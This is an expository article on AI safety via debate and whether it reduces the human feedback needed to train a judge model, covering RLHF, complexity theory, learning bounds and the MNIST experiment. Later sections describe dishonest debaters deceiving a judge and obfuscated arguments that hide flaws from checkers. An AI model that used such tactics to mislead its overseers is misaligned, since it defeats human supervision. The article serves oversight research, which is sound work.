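# Whether debate between AI systems reduces the human feedback needed to specify goals

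## How debate works and what is being counted

Debate is a proposed method of training AI systems in which two of them argue in front of a human judge, whose verdict decides which one earns the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), mainly as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge unaided. Human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect, but Irving and colleagues expected that a model could learn to predict them from less data than the debaters need. The debaters could then practise with that model as the judge. If that is right, debate might reduce the human feedback needed to tell an AI system what people want, though whether it does depends a good deal on what one counts.

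### Learning a goal from human judgements

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to get more of it. Games come with a score that can serve as the reward, but most other tasks do not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write that function. A robot trained on a rough approximation often scores well on it without doing what its owner wanted.

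Written rules about values run into similar trouble. In the essay *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell point out that values depend on many facts. A rule that mentions gender, for example, works only as well as the system recognises gender, and they cite commercial classifiers that erred on 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women. People also often cannot state the rule behind an intuition, though they can usually look at two outcomes and say which is better.

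A system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to watch and reward directly. Christiano and colleagues addressed this by running three processes at once, a method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the first, the system acts, and an ordinary learning algorithm adjusts it to raise its predicted reward. In the second, a person watches pairs of video clips of the behaviour, each a second or two long, and says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The third trains a neural network on those choices to predict the reward for behaviour that no person has seen. This network, which supplies rewards in the person's place, is the judge model (also called the reward model or reward predictor).

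The fitting uses a simple formula. Write R(A) for the total reward that the judge model predicts over clip A. The probability that the person prefers A to B is then taken to be

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

If the two clips have equal total predicted rewards, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A leads by one point and about 88% if A leads by two. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the difference between the totals affects the probability, so the person never has to supply a number. This helps because Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them. They also assumed that one answer in ten is random, to allow for carelessness.

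*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this arrangement as separating learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. Human feedback teaches the system what to achieve, and the system learns how mostly through its own practice, which uses computing time rather than human attention.

### The rules of the game

In RLHF of this kind the person compares outputs and nobody argues about them. Call that direct judging. It fails when an output looks fine to the person and has a flaw that the person cannot see. Debate adds a second system with a reason to point at the flaw. The rules that Irving and colleagues set out are short:

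1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to some limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

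Nobody assigns the sides, so neither debater has to defend a falsehood.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person who asks where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob would win if the debate ended there. Alice then objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look right. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she resigns and Bali wins. The judge could have felt sure of Bali after Bob's opening and sure of Alaska after Alice's objection. The debate therefore continues until a debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels ready to decide sooner.

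The exchange leaves out nearly everything one might say about the two places, such as the beaches, the Alaskan summer and what month it is. A debater also loses by changing her answer. If Alice had replied to Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii", she would have lost, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska. The judge sees only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments.

A judge can learn from a single line of argument because a strong debater picks the line most likely to win. Irving and Askell tell a second version of the story in which the debater for Alaska objects that Bali is too hot. The other debater replies that this person prefers too hot to too cold. The first debater then says that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and the other points out that it is January. A strong debater would foresee this defeat and choose the passport objection as the better chance, so when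 that objection fails, the judge has some evidence that the others would have failed too. If the debaters are bad at predicting which arguments will win, the judge learns little from their choice about the lines they passed over. The inference also assumes that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues put forward as their central claim and regard as an empirical matter in any given setting.

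### Self-play, and answers without a debate

Alice and Bob can be the same network. In self-play, a system improves by competing against a copy of itself, which is how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go and chess. At first each debater only has to beat an opponent that makes random statements, and the task gets harder as the opponent improves. Self-play also keeps the debaters evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater might get away with lies that its opponent cannot refute. In *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Irving explained that one language model can write both the answer and the counterargument, with the reward flipped in between.

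Self-play produces arguments without human help, but every debate still needs a verdict, which a judge model supplies. Irving described first training this model to read a debate and predict which debater a human would name as winner, and then training the debaters against it. People judge some debates to provide the model's training data, and they can test it later by judging a debate that it has also judged.

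Some current experiments have no human judge in the rounds. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. A generator proposed solutions, a critic attacked them, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, served as a judge that stayed fixed throughout. Such an experiment can test whether the game works with a given judge, but not how many human judgements it takes to get a judge that captures what people want, because the right answer in mathematics does not depend on what people want. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which treats debate as a way of labelling rewards, describes the trade-off between human labels, which are expensive, and machine labels, which can be brittle or open to exploitation.

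After training, the system can answer a question without holding a debate. Every debate opens with an answer, and training rewards opening answers that survive attack, so a user can simply take the first move as the answer. For more important questions, Irving mentioned slower options, such as having the system first play a thousand debates against the judge model, or having a person judge a few debates. Ordinarily, though, all the human work happens during training.

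### Three quantities

"Less human feedback" can refer to three different amounts.

Checks within one debate are the points somebody has to examine to settle a single case. The vacation debate has one, which is how long expedited passport service takes. Theorists call the number of these checks query complexity.

Goal data are the human judgements needed to train a judge model that captures what people want. A judgement may be a choice between two answers or a verdict on a whole debate. The number of judgements the model needs to reach a given accuracy is its sample complexity.

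Performance data are all the data and practice a system needs to do the task well, such as the text a language model first learns from, games of self-play, and hours in a simulator. Most of this involves no human judge.

Results about one of these amounts do not carry over to the others. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier theory analyses debate before a judge whose standards the debaters already know, and so largely ignores how they learn those standards. In their own model, the debaters start with a set of standards that the judge might hold. They see one verdict per debate and never see the true answer, and their success is measured by how many wrong answers they propose while learning. A proof that a judge whose standards are known can settle any case with a single check does not limit the number of wrong answers in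 this model.

In an invented example, a travel company trains an assistant by debate. People judge 2,000 debates, each of which depends on one fact that the judge has to check. A judge model learns from the 2,000 verdicts, and the assistant then plays a million debates against it. This makes one check per debate, 2,000 judgements of goal data, and a million games of performance data, plus whatever text the assistant learned from beforehand. If the company later runs ten million games to get a better assistant, the goal data may stay at 2,000 judgements. If the debates become more complicated and need five checks each, every verdict takes longer, but the number of verdicts may still be 2,000.

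### Two comparisons

The company can truthfully advertise one human judgement for every 500 practice games, but that ratio compares goal data with performance data and doesn't show whether debate contributed anything. The ratio would be the same if the company had skipped the arguments, shown people 2,000 pairs of destinations, trained a judge model on their choices and let the assistant practise a million times.

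To find out whether debate reduces the human feedback needed, the company has to compare how much goal data debate and direct judging each need to produce equally good assistants. If debate needs 2,000 judgements and direct judging needs 10,000, debate saves 8,000. If direct judging needs only 1,000, debate doubles the number. Even when debate needs fewer judgements, it might not save time, because a debate takes longer to read than a pair of place names. At five minutes per debate and one minute per pair, 2,000 debates take as many hours to judge as 10,000 comparisons.

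The original argument for a saving compares goal data with performance data. Irving and colleagues say that the judge model can learn from less data than the debaters because judging debates is easier than debating. They also say that developers can reduce the number of human preferences required by using a model of the human judge, a method they take from Christiano and colleagues. But Christiano and colleagues had already trained systems without debate, using feedback on less than 1% of the systems' interactions. Irving and colleagues also concede that debate may find it hard to compete with training in a purely simulated environment, which requires no human input. Debate could still require less goal data than direct judging, but none of these points is an argument that it does.

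On some tasks, it makes no sense to ask how much debate reduces the feedback needed compared with direct judging. More labels average out random mistakes but don't remove an error that nearly everyone makes, so where people cannot recognise a good answer unaided, direct judgements may not be enough, however many are collected. If debate works on these tasks, it makes supervision possible rather than reducing the feedback required. The comparison is clearest on tasks that people can supervise with or without debate.

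There are three positions on whether debate reduces the number of human judgements needed. The first is that it does, because judging an argument is easier than producing one and a judge model can therefore learn from fewer examples. The second is that few judgements are needed even without debate. Ordinary RLHF uses few of them and, as Leike and colleagues suggest, capable systems may already have learned many of the concepts people use to express what they want. The third is that the burden stays the same or grows, for either of two reasons. A judge model may need something near human-level ability to be useful, a worry that Irving himself raised in the Future of Life Institute interview. Or a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what the debaters learn, as Lechner and colleagues prove for their model.

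## The case for a saving: judging is easier than debating

Irving and colleagues base their case for a saving on the assumption that judging a debate is easier than debating, so a judge model need not be as smart as the debaters. If that is right, the amount of goal data that debate needs depends on how hard debates are to judge, not on how good the debaters become. Developers could keep improving the debaters through self-play without collecting new verdicts, as long as the judge model stayed accurate on the new arguments. For this to work, judging has to be easier than debating for a model as well as for a person, which Irving later called an unresolved question. Easier tasks also have to take fewer examples to learn, which Irving and colleagues take for granted.

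Irving and colleagues concede that even if debate reduces the human feedback needed, it might not be competitive with training in a pure simulation. They also suspect that a network may need more capacity to argue for an answer than to know it, though they think looking for counterarguments is a good way to reason anyway. Both concerns are about whether developers would choose debate. A simulator that has little to do with human goals doesn't replace data about those goals, because it gives a system no information about what people want.

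### From direct answers to flaws of flaws

Irving and colleagues order tasks by how much help a person needs to supervise them. A person can do some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper, and the AI system can learn these by copying. A person cannot do other tasks but can still recognise success at them. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving gave the example that he is bad at gymnastics but can tell when somebody does a graceful flip.

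In the next group of tasks, a person can't judge an answer directly and needs a second system to point out its flaw. But that objection may also be flawed, as Alice's passport objection was, and then someone has to point that out too. In the interview, Irving said he had first imagined a module that explains answers, then another that explains the explanations, and so on. He thought this added ridiculous complexity until DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo appeared. If each module looks for flaws in the previous module's output, the process becomes a zero-sum game, and AlphaGo had shown how well machines could learn such games.

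Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them, has the same hierarchy. Irving and colleagues replace the person with an algorithm H that reads a question q and any statements made about it, then outputs true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

| Statements before H decides | Condition for "true" | Complexity class | Comparable training method |
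|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | two-round games |
| n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| grows with the question | the same, with more turns | PSPACE | games of variable length |

The symbol ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀y means "for every y". With two statements, the answer is "true" if Alice can make a statement x that H accepts whatever reply y Bob gives. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long.

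H remains a fast algorithm in every row of the table. Harder questions require more turns and stronger debaters, but not a judge with more computing power. This is the best theoretical reason to think that a judge model could stay much weaker than the systems it supervises. Irving and colleagues call the comparison only an analogy, since it assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power. It also assumes that H already exists, so it gives no estimate of how many examples a model would need to learn H.

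### One line of argument for a whole tree

A judge who hears a few turns of a debate sees very little of what bears on the question, but Irving and colleagues show how that can be enough with an example about counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are actually 172. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 97 below 512 and 75 from 512 upwards, so if her two figures add up to 173, at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, say a claim of 98 for the lower half, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After ten splits, they disagree about a single number. The judge has only had to do ten additions and test whether that number is prime. If Alice had given the true counts throughout, Bob would have had no wrong count to point to.

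Alice committed herself to a figure for each branch and Bob chose which one to dispute, so the judge can ignore the branches that the debate skipped. This only works if Bob knows where the error is, but then a single check can settle a very large question. Later theory goes further in *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025), where a learner with two competing advisers, one of them honest, picks a model nearly as good as the better of two after one query to the truth.

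Go is an example of how this might reduce the goal data as well as the checks. Only a person about as strong as AlphaZero can assess one of its moves, so a model that judged single moves directly would have to learn something close to expert play. But if two copies of AlphaZero play the game to the end, a novice can name the winner by counting the score, and a model of the novice only has to learn to count. Irving and colleagues use the example to show that a weak judge can supervise a strong player. It also provides the comparison with direct judging that their remark about data lacks. Debate should need fewer judgements wherever the verdict on a finished debate follows a simpler rule than the verdict on an answer alone.

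It is unclear how often judging is easier, because most questions about what people want have no final score to check. In a debate over the vacation question, the judge doesn't have to think of the passport. But the judge still has to know whether this person likes heat, as a direct judge would, and also has to follow the argument about passports.

Some questions are also hard to settle in a short debate. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a simple model in which debaters take turns revealing true facts, and the judge updates on each fact without considering why the debater chose it. Suppose a machine works only if all twenty of its parts work, and they all do. Each debater may reveal ten facts. The honest one shows ten working parts, and the dishonest one uses his turns on irrelevant facts. A judge who gives each unseen part an even chance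 of working then puts the probability that the machine works at about one in a thousand. If the question is instead whether the number of working parts is odd or even, a single unseen part leaves the judge at 50%. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising problems that each take a turn to dismiss, until the judge runs out of patience.

The debaters in this model cannot make general claims, which Kovařík and Carey think are critical to the success of debate. Allowing such claims does make debate work in the machine example. Alice can say that all twenty parts work, and Bob then has to name a broken one. For the odd-or-even question, Alice can state the answer for each half of the parts, as she did with the primes.

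Irving and colleagues built a website to try this with people. Two human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a human judge doesn't. The debaters can say what they like, but each may reveal only one pixel. If Alice says a spot is the cat's green eye, Bob has to call it something else, perhaps a blade of grass, and Alice can reply that grass would continue above or below the spot. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though they had only played it informally.

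### Why a simpler rule might need fewer examples

Suppose, then, that the judge's task really is simpler. A standard theorem in learning theory connects simplicity with the number of examples. A learner has to find a rule that sorts cases into two kinds, such as debates that Alice won and debates that Bob won. It has a finite list H of candidate rules, one of which is correct. (This H is a list, unlike the judge H above.) The learner sees m examples with correct labels and picks any rule on the list that agrees with all of them. The lecture notes *PAC Learning* give the guarantee in this form: with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases if

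m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where |H| is the number of rules on the list.

Mohri gives the proof in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). For example, a rule that is wrong on 5% of cases has about a 0.6% chance of agreeing with 100 random examples. The list contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

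The logarithm of |H| measures how long a description it takes to pick out one rule. With 100 bits, one can distinguish 2¹⁰⁰ rules. Take ε = δ = 0.05, so that the learner should be right on at least 95% of new cases, with 95% confidence:

- A rule of 100 bits needs 20 × (69.3 + 3.0), or about 1,450 examples.
- A rule of 10,000 bits needs 20 × (6,931.5 + 3.0), or about 139,000 examples.

If the judge's rule took 100 bits to describe and the debaters' took 10,000, learning to judge from labelled examples would take about 1% as much data as learning to debate the same way. These lengths are only illustrative, and the result depends on some strong assumptions.

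The theorem first assumes a fixed distribution, meaning that new cases come from the same source as the examples. Debaters in training keep changing their arguments, so the judge model faces new kinds of debate. The theorem also assumes that the labels are correct and that some rule on the list fits them all, but people make mistakes and disagree. Mohri calls the case in which no rule fits perfectly typical in practice, and gives a weaker bound for it. Under this bound, guaranteeing that the error on new cases is within five percentage points of the error on the examples takes about 14,600 examples for the 100-bit rule and about 1.39 million for the 10,000-bit rule. The ratio between them hardly changes, but halving the margin now quadruples the number of examples instead of doubling it.

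Finally, the formula gives an upper bound on the number of examples needed, and a learner may manage with far fewer. Mohri notes that the bound is loose when the list is long, so the calculation cannot show that the longer rule actually needs 139,000 examples.

A more basic difficulty with using this theorem to support the 2018 argument is that the theorem is about rules with *short descriptions*. Irving and colleagues say that judging is *easier*, which suggests that it takes less skill or computing, but a rule can be easy to apply without being short. For example, an arbitrary list of verdicts on cases that differ in twenty yes-or-no features covers about a million cases. Looking up a verdict takes a moment, but specifying the list takes about a million bits. The theorem's bound is then about 14.5 million examples, and Mohri points out that the number actually needed for rules of this kind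 also grows exponentially with the number of features. If human preferences are a long list of particulars, they could be easy to apply and still take many examples to learn.

The reverse also happens. A program that plays perfect Go by trying every possible continuation is short to write down but would never finish running. Mohri's own example is a family of logical formulas. A modest number of examples is enough to identify one, but on a standard assumption, finding a formula that fits them takes an impractical amount of computing. So ease of judging does not by itself establish that a judge model needs little data. For that, the rule behind people's verdicts has to be short or resemble something the model has already learned.

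### Evidence from judge models without debate

Another problem for the theorem is that developers often build the judge model from the same kind of neural network as the system it judges. The two then have equally long lists of candidate rules, so the bound gives the same number of examples for both. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) raise this objection but suggest that networks trained in the usual way seem to favour simple rules. A simple verdict may therefore take fewer examples to learn, even if the network could have represented a complicated one. In their maze example, a network learning which routes are good needs comparisons in which a route that reaches the goal without crossing a wall beats some other route. A network learning to walk the maze from comparisons needs to know the order of preference among the directions at every cell.

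Swamy and colleagues tested the idea on writing summaries. One method adjusts the writing model to fit people's preferences directly. The other first trains a judge model on the same preferences, has the writer produce 25 summaries of each text, and uses the summaries the judge rates highest and lowest as a new training pair. The language model GPT-4o rated the second method's summaries better, although the method used no additional human data. This was surprising because Swamy and colleagues had also proved that the two methods give the same result under ideal conditions with equally expressive models. Of the explanations they tested, they found the most support for the judge's rule being simpler than the writer's. A judge much smaller than the writer picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

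That is decent evidence that judging can be simpler than producing, at least for summaries. But Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the judge model, not the number of human preferences it learned from. The experiment also didn't involve debate, and ordinary RLHF already has any saving that comes from using a judge model.

*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) reports a theorem from earlier work. If a system imitates n demonstrations by experts who solve a task in different ways, its shortfall can shrink no faster than 1/√n. The error of a learned verifier, a model that scores proposed actions, shrinks at roughly 1/n. With a hundred times as much data, the imitator's shortfall would fall by a factor of ten at best, and the verifier's error by a factor of about a hundred. This favours learning to judge over learning from demonstrations, but it gives no reason to prefer judging debates to judging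 answers, since both avoid the slower rate in the same way.

### The digit experiment

The only experiment in "AI safety via debate" with measured results uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The debaters saw the whole image and the judge saw only a few pixels, so that the debaters' extra information stood in for greater ability. Irving and colleagues first trained two neural networks as judges, one to name the digit from six nonzero pixels chosen at random and the other from four. The six-pixel judge was right 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%. The researchers then kept both judges fixed, because training them together with the debaters would have required the correct answer during the game, and debate has to work without it.

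One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and each named its digit at the start. They took turns revealing pixels, which neither could falsify, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits it rated as more likely. The debaters chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search rather than with trained networks. For each move, the search sampled 10,000 possible continuations of the game and used the judge to evaluate the outcomes. Irving and colleagues ran games with each of the nine wrong digits for every image, averaging over repeated games to reduce noise, and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any wrong digit won. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images in six-pixel games and 85.2% in four-pixel games.

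Part of this improvement comes from the rules, because the judge chooses among ten digits on its own but between only two in the debate. Irving and colleagues also tried a version in which the liar named no digit and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit among the ten. The honest debater then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, gains of 15 and 11.5 percentage points over random pixels. When the liar had to commit to a digit, the gains were 29.5 and 37 points. The smaller gains better measure what well-chosen pixels contribute, since the judge faces the same ten-way choice as it does on its own, although the liar chooses half the pixels. The larger gains show how much it helps to make the liar commit to one digit.

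The lies that still worked mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest debater could not point to a black spot where an 8 would have been white.

Debate produced more accurate results with the same judge and no further labels. But Irving and colleagues did not vary the number of labels, so the experiment can't show whether debate would make up for training the judge on fewer. The six-pixel judge trained on 3.84 million partly hidden images (30,000 batches of 128), which reused the same labelled digits many times. Measuring a saving in goal data would require training judges on, say, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 labelled digits, and comparing how many labels each method needs to reach the same accuracy. The honest debater's advantage might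 shrink with a judge trained on only 500 digits, because the judge would make more mistakes for the liar to find.

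## How few human checks one debate needs, in theory

The judge in the digit experiment saw at most six pixels of each image. Theorists have since asked how little a judge can look at in debates about much larger questions, such as whether a long contract is sound. The answers can be very small, but they are the number of checks within a single debate, not the number of judged debates needed to train a judge model.

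### One clause of a contract

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a language model that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, and checking this takes human judgement. Paying experts to read a whole contract to produce one training label would cost far too much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a rater needs to see only a few sentences, however long the contract is.

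The theorems model human judgement as an oracle, which in complexity theory is a black box that answers a question in one step without showing how. The task is a set of instructions, such as "check that every clause is fair", some of which call on the oracle. A debater consults the oracle by predicting what a person would say, using what it learned in pre-training or self-play, but when the judge consults it, an actual person answers. Only the judge's calls take up human time, so the theorems count those.

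The simplest protocol is cross-examination. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses. Alice writes out her reasoning and verdict for every clause, Bob names one clause where he thinks she went wrong, and a person checks that clause. If Alice was right throughout, she passes the check whichever clause Bob names. If she approved a bad clause, Bob can find it by going through the same 1,000 clauses himself, and the check reveals her mistake. With 10,000 clauses, the debaters do ten times as much work, but the person still checks only one clause.

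Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which Alice states where the work stood at the halfway point instead of writing everything out. Bob says which half contains the error, and they divide that half in the same way, much as they did with the primes, until one step is left for the judge to check. A task of a million steps takes 20 halvings.

The name "doubly-efficient" refers to the debaters as well as the judge. In the 2018 theory, an honest debater might need exponentially many computing steps to win. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side needs about T log T steps for a task of T steps, which is little more than doing the task once. The honest side wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. Alice may also propose the solution herself, for example by drafting the contract and then arguing for it.

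This efficiency depends on two demanding assumptions. The debaters must be able to write out an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end. They must also predict human judgements very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate AI systems. Because the proof assumes the debaters already know how people judge, it cannot show how much human feedback they would need to learn this.

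### When people disagree

People often disagree about whether a clause is fair. For such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a second protocol in which the oracle says yes with some probability. Their example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to collect the existing studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgement. The debate goes like this:

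1. At each step, Alice states the probability of a yes. For a question of judgement, this is the share of people who would say yes.
2. Each debater supplies a random number, and the two numbers together decide whether the step counts as a yes. It does so with the probability Alice stated, and neither debater can fix the outcome.
3. Bob can stop the debate at any step by disputing Alice's probability.
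4. If he does, the judge puts that one question to people many times. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close to her figure, and otherwise Bob wins.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step stands.

Suppose Alice leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects and about three quarters of the raters find the flaw, Alice wins, even though a quarter disagree with her.

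The number of answers the judge has to collect grows with K² but not with the length of the task. K measures how sensitive the final result is to small changes in people's opinions. If K is 1, shifting every probability by one percentage point shifts the probability of the final result by at most one point.

In the published protocol, the judge collects 192d² ln 100 answers to a single question, where d is 150K rounded up. For K = 1, that is about 20 million answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use different constants in a version of the proof that they checked by computer, but some of these answers are needed for the precision the protocol requires. With K = 1, the judge has to decide whether the true share is within 1/600 of Alice's figure, and an ordinary opinion poll would need about 350,000 answers to be that precise. The proof gives the honest side only a 60% chance of winning. Repeating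 the debate and taking the majority result would raise that to 95% after about 65 debates.

The contract is a bad case for this protocol. If the contract is acceptable only when all 1,000 clauses are, lowering each clause's chance of approval by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the chance that all of them pass by about 63 points. K is then about 1,000, and K² is a million, far more than the number of clauses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that their protocol saves human judgements only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps. K would be lower if the instructions asked several people about each clause and went by the majority, because an occasional dissenting vote would no longer change the result.

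### Twenty-three bits

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, look for the exact minimum in a simpler setting without an oracle. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate together, that a judge must read to decide every case correctly. Here the question is a function f that takes n bits and returns yes or no. A circuit computes f by passing the bits through a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. For instance, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1.

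Cross-examination gives an upper limit for a circuit with s gates:

1. Alice, who argues for "no", writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob named. Picking out one of s gates takes log₂ s bits.
4. The judge reads three more bits, which are Alice's value for that gate and for its two inputs, and checks whether they fit the type of gate.

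The total is log₂ s + 3 bits. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, this makes 23 bits, 20 to read Bob's pointer and 3 to check the gate. If every value on Alice's list follows from the ones before it, the list is simply the true computation and ends in the true answer. So if she wants to end in a false answer, she has to get at least one gate wrong, and Bob can point to it. (If her list ends in "yes", he points to that.)

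The debaters could also trace the error back from the output, taking turns choosing which input of the current gate to follow. The judge then reads one bit for each layer of the circuit and one bit of its input. This works well for shallow circuits, but if the million gates were stacked in 1,000 layers, the judge would have to read 1,001 bits instead of 23.

The same method reduces the judge's work. If a debate ends with the judge doing a long calculation, Alice can write out that calculation too, and Bob can point to one gate in it. A new judge then checks only that gate. Irving and colleagues showed that debate with a fast judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, so for any of these problems a judge needs to read only O(log n) bits, meaning at most some fixed multiple of log n.

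The full theorem also holds in reverse, so the functions a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length piece of advice for each input length. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each position based on the earlier bits, has at most 2^ℓ places to look. If ℓ is a constant multiple of log n, that number is polynomial in n. The debate can then be cut down to polynomial length, and the advice can list where the judge should look in each situation.

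Counting places this way also gives a lower bound. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, each bit must be among the places where the judge might look, so 2^ℓ must be at least n and the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. Choosing places at random hardly helps, since a judge who may be wrong a third of the time still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

For an input of n = one million bits, the theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a function that depends on every bit needs at least 20 queries. The upper limit depends on the size of the judge's circuit, and is 43 queries for n² gates and 63 for n³. The theorems therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion that around 20 queries are enough however complex the problem, though the true number could still be close to 20 for many problems. Proving that some problem in NP needs even log₂ n + 6 queries would also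 prove that it needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best known bound of that kind is about 5n.

### What the counts leave out

In the 2026 model, the judge already knows the function f. If f stood for "this contract is what the client wants", somebody would first have to write down a circuit for what the client wants. Goal data are used to learn that circuit. The 23 bits are for checking one contract once the circuit exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems how human value judgements and limits on the debaters' computing power would affect the count. Their proofs assume the debaters have unbounded computing power.

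Bits are also a poor measure of human work. Twenty of the 23 bits only give the location to check, and a person would read them as a single number, such as "gate 714,203". The remaining three support one easy decision. By contrast, a person who answers one yes-or-no question about a contract returns a single bit but may have to spend an hour reading the clause and the definitions it refers to. Counting checks does not establish how long a human review takes, as *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out.

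Zhang and colleagues also observe that the theorems on doubly-efficient debate define the correct answer by human judgement. In the noisy version people can disagree, but the share who say yes still counts as the truth, even if most people make the same mistake. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their results hold when human judgement is wrong on some questions.

Even one check per debate adds up if a person has to judge every debate. Without a judge model, the travel company in the earlier example would need a million human checks for its million practice debates.

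### Flaws that nobody can find

Cross-examination needs only one check because Bob can find the error, which he does in the contract example by going through everything Alice wrote. This is impractical when the full argument is very long. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a computer program. Under the 2023 rules, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works before Bob raised any objection.

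In a recursive debate, like the one about counting primes, Alice divides her claim into a few smaller claims, and Bob picks the one she has to divide next. She never has to produce most of the full argument. But Alice now decides how to divide the claim, and she can choose a division that hides the flaw.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. An obfuscated argument is a long argument that both debaters know is flawed, though neither can locate the flaw. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, which suggests that debaters could come to use them during training.

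Their example uses a large number that is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the numbers below it into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. To win, he has to pick a range that contains a factor, then the part of that range that contains it, and so on, but he can do no better than guess.

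Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of them is wrong, and neither she nor Bob knows which. If people check k different steps chosen at random, they have a k in 1,000 chance of finding the error. A 95% chance takes 950 checks, nearly as many as checking every step. If each debate allows only one check, a dishonest Alice wins 999 debates in 1,000. If Bob knew where the error was, one check would be enough.

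The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he says there must be an error somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

### Letting Bob be unsure

Prover-estimator debate changes what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to give reasonable probabilities, and it is Alice who has to show where he is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out these steps:

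1. Alice, the prover, answers the question yes or no. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the true answer is yes. Alice's first reward is larger the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
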